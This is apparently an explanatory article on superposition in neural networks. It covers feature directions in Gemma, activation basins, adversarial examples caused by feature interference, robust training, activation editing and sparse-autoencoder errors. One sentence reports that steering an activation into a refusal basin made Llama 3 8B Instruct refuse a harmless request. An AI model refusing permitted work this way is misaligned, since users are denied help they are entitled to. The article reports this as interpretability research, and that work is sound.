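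Their best candidates for feature directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They subtracted the average activations for one set of prompts from those for the other. This gave 33 directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. They also tested frequently active sparse autoencoder directions and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers.

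| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |

The directions from unrelated prompts are the most useful control, because they also come from differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the paired-prompt directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The paired-prompt result also held in the other five models and when they changed the layers, the threshold or how they measured the change.

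The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. The true effect could be stronger, because the candidate directions may be slightly wrong. In a toy network built to remove noise, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

A value above 2 matters because, with p = 2, a model can't favour more directions than it has dimensions. But the experiment used only 33 directions, far fewer than the dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, so it doesn't show that the model exceeds that limit. It also didn't examine neurons. A model with separate neurons for each feature, each with its own threshold, could respond more strongly to single features than to mixtures. The result is good evidence that the models treat some meaningful directions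 specially, but only weak evidence that they compute with shared neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that the resistance to small changes might be general robustness unrelated to interference, or that the model might pull unusual activations back towards the region that normal text occupies. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

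Later work gives some support to the idea that models pull activations towards normal ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. At many layers, the artificial vectors became shorter while real ones became longer. After more layers, the artificial vectors began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones, which suggests that the models had moved them to a more normal region.

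The real activations seemed to lie in separate *basins*, regions in which the layers draw nearby points together. The layers usually pushed points apart somewhere between two real activations, but usually not between two artificial ones. Moving a single token's activation into a basin associated with refusals made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request.

These basins are evidence that language models correct some disturbances, and Finlayson and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the feedforward layers, which contain the neurons. But a network could have basins whether each neuron serves one feature or several. A more direct test would be to identify the functions that one feedforward layer computes and the neurons that compute each one, then check whether there are more functions than neurons. Researchers could also repeat the swap test from the 50-neuron network, moving one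 feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

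## Do later layers keep dog heads and car fronts apart?

Two features can share neurons and still reach later layers as separate things. Whether a dog head and a car front are "the same thing" to a network therefore depends on what the rest of the network can do with the shared activations. The phrase could mean any of the following:

- No read-out can tell a dog head from a car front using the layer's activations.
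- The activations differ, but the network's later layers respond to both in the same way.
- Later layers tell the two apart only as long as they never appear together.

### Four photographs

To test all three, a researcher needs photographs that show only a dog head, only a car front, both, and neither. The table gives the activations under three of the toy codes, with each feature set to 1 when it is present.

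| Code | Neither | Dog head | Car front | Both | What no read-out can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A dog head and a car front |
| Opposite-sign | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Both and neither |
| Spread over three neurons | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | Nothing |

When two inputs produce identical activations, no read-out can separate them, however complex. Shi and colleagues state this limit only for inputs that the network can receive. If no photograph contained both features, the opposite-sign code would lose no information.

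A read-out can also succeed when the network hardly uses the difference. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, deleting one of Pythia's French neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have other neurons that carry the same information, or it may make little use of that information.

A researcher could directly test whether later layers distinguish dog heads from car fronts by swapping their patterns in the shared layer. The researcher would record the pattern that a car front produces there, substitute it for the dog head's pattern while the network processes a photo of a dog, and check whether the later layers respond differently.

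An image classifier that labels beagles and sports cars correctly must respond differently to them somewhere, but the difference might come from fur and metal rather than from the dog head and the car front. The sceptic in the 2022 thread allowed for this, asking how a later layer could tell a dog head from a car front unless other features held the same information.

### One odd concept or two ordinary ones?

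The sceptic grants that one number can carry a lot of information, and now holds that the shared unit stands for the single concept "dog head or car front". This view is harder to dismiss than the original one, because a network need not use the categories people use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have done little to identify concepts that are important in a model but match no human category.

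Some neurons fit an unusual description better than a simple one. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical combinations of simpler concepts. Many of the vision neurons detected something abstract but coherent, while others detected several unrelated features.

A neuron in a language model can appear to respond to two concepts when it responds to one that the researcher overlooked. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside may simply track the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the overlap between different meanings of the same word with the overlap between different words that share a meaning. Sharing a word consistently produced more overlap, in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Standard measures would count this overlap as superposition of two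 unrelated concepts.

However, "or" can join any two things, so finding an "or" description that fits a neuron is weak evidence that the network has such a concept. People also find patterns easily. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT and found a pattern in 80% of them. They found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

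The best argument for two concepts is still the reply from the 2022 thread that the toy network's own output gives a correct value for each feature when only one is present. A network that represented only "dog head or car front" could not do this. The argument is weaker for a trained classifier or language model, because nobody trained it to reconstruct its features. If a researcher's decoder can recover them, that shows only that the information is available.

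If the two features never appear together, the remaining disagreement is mostly about words. A number that carries an opposite-sign code could represent two features that exclude each other or one property with three possible values, and both descriptions fit every training input. They differ for a photograph that contains both features, where two independent concepts should give two positive readings, while a three-valued property has no value for the combination. Neither feature can be read from the opposite-sign code in that case, so the sceptic's description of a single property fits it better. Both can still be read from the spread code, which favours the reply.

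### A dog in front of a car

In a wide layer, two features that are active at once should interfere with each other only slightly. If their directions overlap as much as random directions typically do in GPT-2's residual stream, each feature would change the other's reading by less than 4% when both are at full strength.

Features are harder to tell apart when more of them are present. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Garg and colleagues about a layer with d possible features, at most k of which are present at once. If one fixed linear read-out must recover every feature to within a chosen error, the layer's width must grow almost in proportion to k², but only in proportion to the logarithm of d. Doubling k therefore requires roughly four times the width, while doubling d requires only slightly more. A read-out that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations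 can work with a width roughly proportional to k, if the features' directions are suitable.

Reading both features is still easier than detecting their combination. Hänni and colleagues proved that a flat boundary can separate the presence of each feature from its absence even when no single layer of neurons makes the combination linearly detectable. A network could therefore recognise a dog head and a car front but be unable to act on the two together in its next layer.

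A photograph of both a dog and a car is also a milder test than it seems, because vision networks keep a separate value of each neuron for each position or patch. A dog on the left and a car on the right may therefore activate the same neuron without affecting the same value. The two features can interfere where they fall within the same field of view, or after the network combines information from different positions.

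There are few direct tests of this. Mu and Andreas used their descriptions of neurons to make "copy-paste" images that changed the network's output in predictable ways. These images show a classifier unusual combinations of objects, but a change in the output does not reveal whether the network stopped representing the original object or merely gave more weight to the new one.

The closest test in language models used Pythia's neurons for word combinations such as "social security". Shi and colleagues report that single neurons distinguished a compound from other pairs that shared one of its words, so they did not just detect either word alone. But this result is about words that form a phrase, not two unrelated features that share a neuron.

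A more direct test would be to paste a car front into photographs of dogs and measure the readings for both features. The control would be an object of the same size that the shared neuron does not respond to, since any pasted object may cover part of the dog or otherwise affect the classifier. If the two features interfere, the car front should reduce the dog reading more than the control does. The same test would work for ResNet-50's channel 1660, with a digital clock beside a cauliflower.

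### Attacks that exploit overlap

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still label it correctly. Superposition may explain why these exist. Ordinary inputs contain few features at once, so the features interfere little with one another, but an attacker can combine many tiny changes whose false signals add up.

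With 50,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the squared overlaps between a target feature and all the others add up to about 65. An attacker who could adjust every feature freely could divide a change of total length 0.1 among the other features, in proportion to their overlaps with the target. This would shift the target's reading by 0.1 × √65, or about 0.8, while the typical feature changed by less than 0.0005. Changing the target alone by 0.1 would shift its reading by only 0.1. An actual attack would achieve less, because real inputs don't allow this much control and a negative bias can absorb some of the shift.

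Elhage and colleagues saw this effect in their toy models. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. The researchers hesitated to say how much this explains in practice, because there are other good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism in a small linear classifier. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into fewer numbers than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Since they could recalculate the correct label after any change, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct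 label.

For a change of fixed length, the one that most raises the score of class b relative to class a is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Here E is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_a and w_b are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. The two-number layer has a dog head at (1, 0), a car front at (0, 1) and a traffic light at (0.6, 0.8), and an attack from "dog" to "car" pushes along (−1, 1). The inner products with this vector are −1 for the dog head, 1 for the car front and 0.2 for the traffic light, so the best attack also adds a little traffic light, even though it is evidence for neither class. If the traffic light's direction were perpendicular to the other two, adding it would have no effect.

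A standard search for attacks found changes that closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. This match is less informative than it looks, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, whether or not its class directions overlap.

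The controls are better evidence. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the layer's width fixed and added classes, the network became easier to attack. They also trained networks in which one class had to stay perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the inputs for that class.

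Interference may also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes at different angles, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes constrained the angles and raised the rate to 33%. When the correlations formed a ring, the arrangements became almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Only the relative angles matter, because rotating the whole arrangement leaves the best attack unchanged.

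Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. For each attack, they compared the changes in the other classes' scores with those classes' overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten.

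This supports the mechanism but is only a correlation. With only two numbers, all ten class scores depend on the same values, so the two patterns have little room to differ. The narrow network also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the wider one. Similar correlations appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay confined the activations to a few dimensions. But Shi and colleagues note that resistance to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Relieving the crowding in the last layer was therefore not enough to protect the network. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

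Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one. They trained ReLU autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and made the features rarer to increase superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair gets interference from only one other feature, so an attacker has few small signals to add up. This could explain the dip, though Gorton and Lewis leave its cause as an open question.

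Their evidence from ResNet-18, a real image classifier, is less direct. At the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the number of active autoencoder directions per input from about 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase is consistent with an attack that works through many interfering features, but a strong disturbance might activate many directions for other reasons.

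### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. *Adversarial training* includes attacked inputs in the training data. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, it lowered the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison it roughly halved the average interference. In ResNet-18, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct without changing how features overlap, and they had no way to alter superposition directly in a real network.

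Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi gave the toy model 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

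The sizes of the features may largely explain this result. Each attack could be up to a tenth as long as the average input, whose length comes mainly from the strong features. With each feature absent 88% of the time, that allows a change of about 1, while a weak feature that is present has a value of about 0.19. An attack can therefore create or erase any weak feature, so a network gains little by reconstructing them. Elimadi also reports that the features the model kept were close to opposite pairs. This finding is less certain because the published formula for interference gives one value per hidden number instead of one per feature.

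Robust training does not always have this effect in trained classifiers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. They calculated each direction's share p of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

If ten directions are equally active, F is 10. If one accounts for 91% of the activity and the other nine for 1% each, F is about 1.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

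In small networks that told two classes apart, adversarial training raised F by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

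Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity has to prune them. This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition. But F also rises when activity spreads more evenly across the same features, and it doesn't measure whether the features' directions overlap. F also depends on the autoencoder, so the deepest layers may have gained fewer features than the fourfold increase suggests.

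Despite both findings, a vulnerable network still distinguishes dog heads from car fronts in ordinary photographs. It fails on combinations of features that someone constructed to cause errors.

### Editing one feature without disturbing another

Overlap also matters when researchers edit a network's activations. If two features' directions have an overlap of 0.05, adding 200 units along one changes the reading of the other by 10. If later layers use that reading, an edit meant for one concept also affects the other.

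Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to make such edits more precise. They further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions, penalizing the squared overlaps between directions, and inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it. They then adapted the language model to work with it. The penalty reduced the overlaps, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

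In the test, Miller and colleagues replaced one first name with another inside the model. They found directions for 12 names and tried every swap on 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In another case, they replaced "Mike" with a direction associated with aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

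Other measures improved less. The share of the original answer's text that reappeared in the same order rose from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, but it was lower at the two intermediate settings, at 0.746 and 0.730. A name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so an unchanged result is an easy test of whether an edit stays isolated. The language model also had to adapt to the new autoencoder, so the experiment shows that less overlap can help with editing, but not how much interference the original Gemma had.

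*Signal in the Noise* (2025) found that editing a single neuron tended to change a model's output more if the neuron was connected to more features. Some neurons were connected to over 500 groups of similar features. Silencing them had less effect than silencing less polysemantic neurons, but amplifying them often had a much greater effect. This fits the idea that editing a shared neuron disturbs many features at once. However, a large change in the output is not by itself evidence of interference, because the most connected neurons might just have more influence.

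When a word has several meanings, filtering out the effect of the shared word can help separate them. Ait Hou and Hwa found that this made edits to a model's knowledge more selective and helped identify which meaning of a word a text used.

### Mergers made by the network and by the dictionary

A network may merge two features into one if separating them doesn't help with its task, as some InceptionV1 neurons do with dog heads facing left and right. Toy networks can also merge features that often appear together, and in McGrath's "confused feature" regime they can merge even unrelated ones. In trained networks, the clearest candidates for merging are obviously related, such as two meanings of one word. These examples give little reason to think a network would merge dog heads and car fronts.

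A sparse autoencoder can also merge features that the network keeps separate. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that this happens when features are correlated and the dictionary has fewer directions than the network has features. They call it *hedging*, and think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models.

Suppose a car adds (1, 0) and a road adds (0, 1). Half of the photographs with cars also contain a road, and roads never appear without cars. If the dictionary has only one direction and that direction is (1, 0), it can't represent the road, and the average squared error on photographs with cars is 0.5. Tilting the direction to about (0.85, 0.53) reduces the error to 0.19. The dictionary's single direction then represents "car, probably on a road", although the network stores the car and the road as two perpendicular features.

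*Absorption* is a different error, in which the direction for a specific feature also includes a more general one. If an animal adds (1, 0) to the activations and a dog adds a further (0, 1), a photograph of a dog produces (1, 1). A dictionary can represent this with an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each with a value of 1, or with a "dog" direction of (1, 1) alone. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses less total activity. The "animal" direction is then active on cats and horses but not on dogs.

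Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary direction in Gemma 2 2B that was active on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A direction specific to "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Removing that direction sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other direction had little effect. A researcher who looked only at the first direction would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short".

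A merged direction is a mistake only if the network keeps the features apart. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of autoencoder features blended different senses of a word, and some of these blends probably reflect how the model treats the word. Training wider dictionaries can help show where a merger came from, because hedging becomes less severe as the dictionary grows. A merger that disappears in a wider dictionary probably came from the smaller dictionary. But a wider dictionary can also split a single feature into several directions, so a separation doesn't prove there are two concepts.

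A second check is to train a read-out on labelled photographs of dog heads and car fronts. If it can separate them where the dictionary can't, the layer contains a difference that the dictionary missed. The photographs need similar backgrounds and textures, or the read-out may learn to separate roads from lawns instead. Swapping the two patterns would then show whether later layers use the difference.
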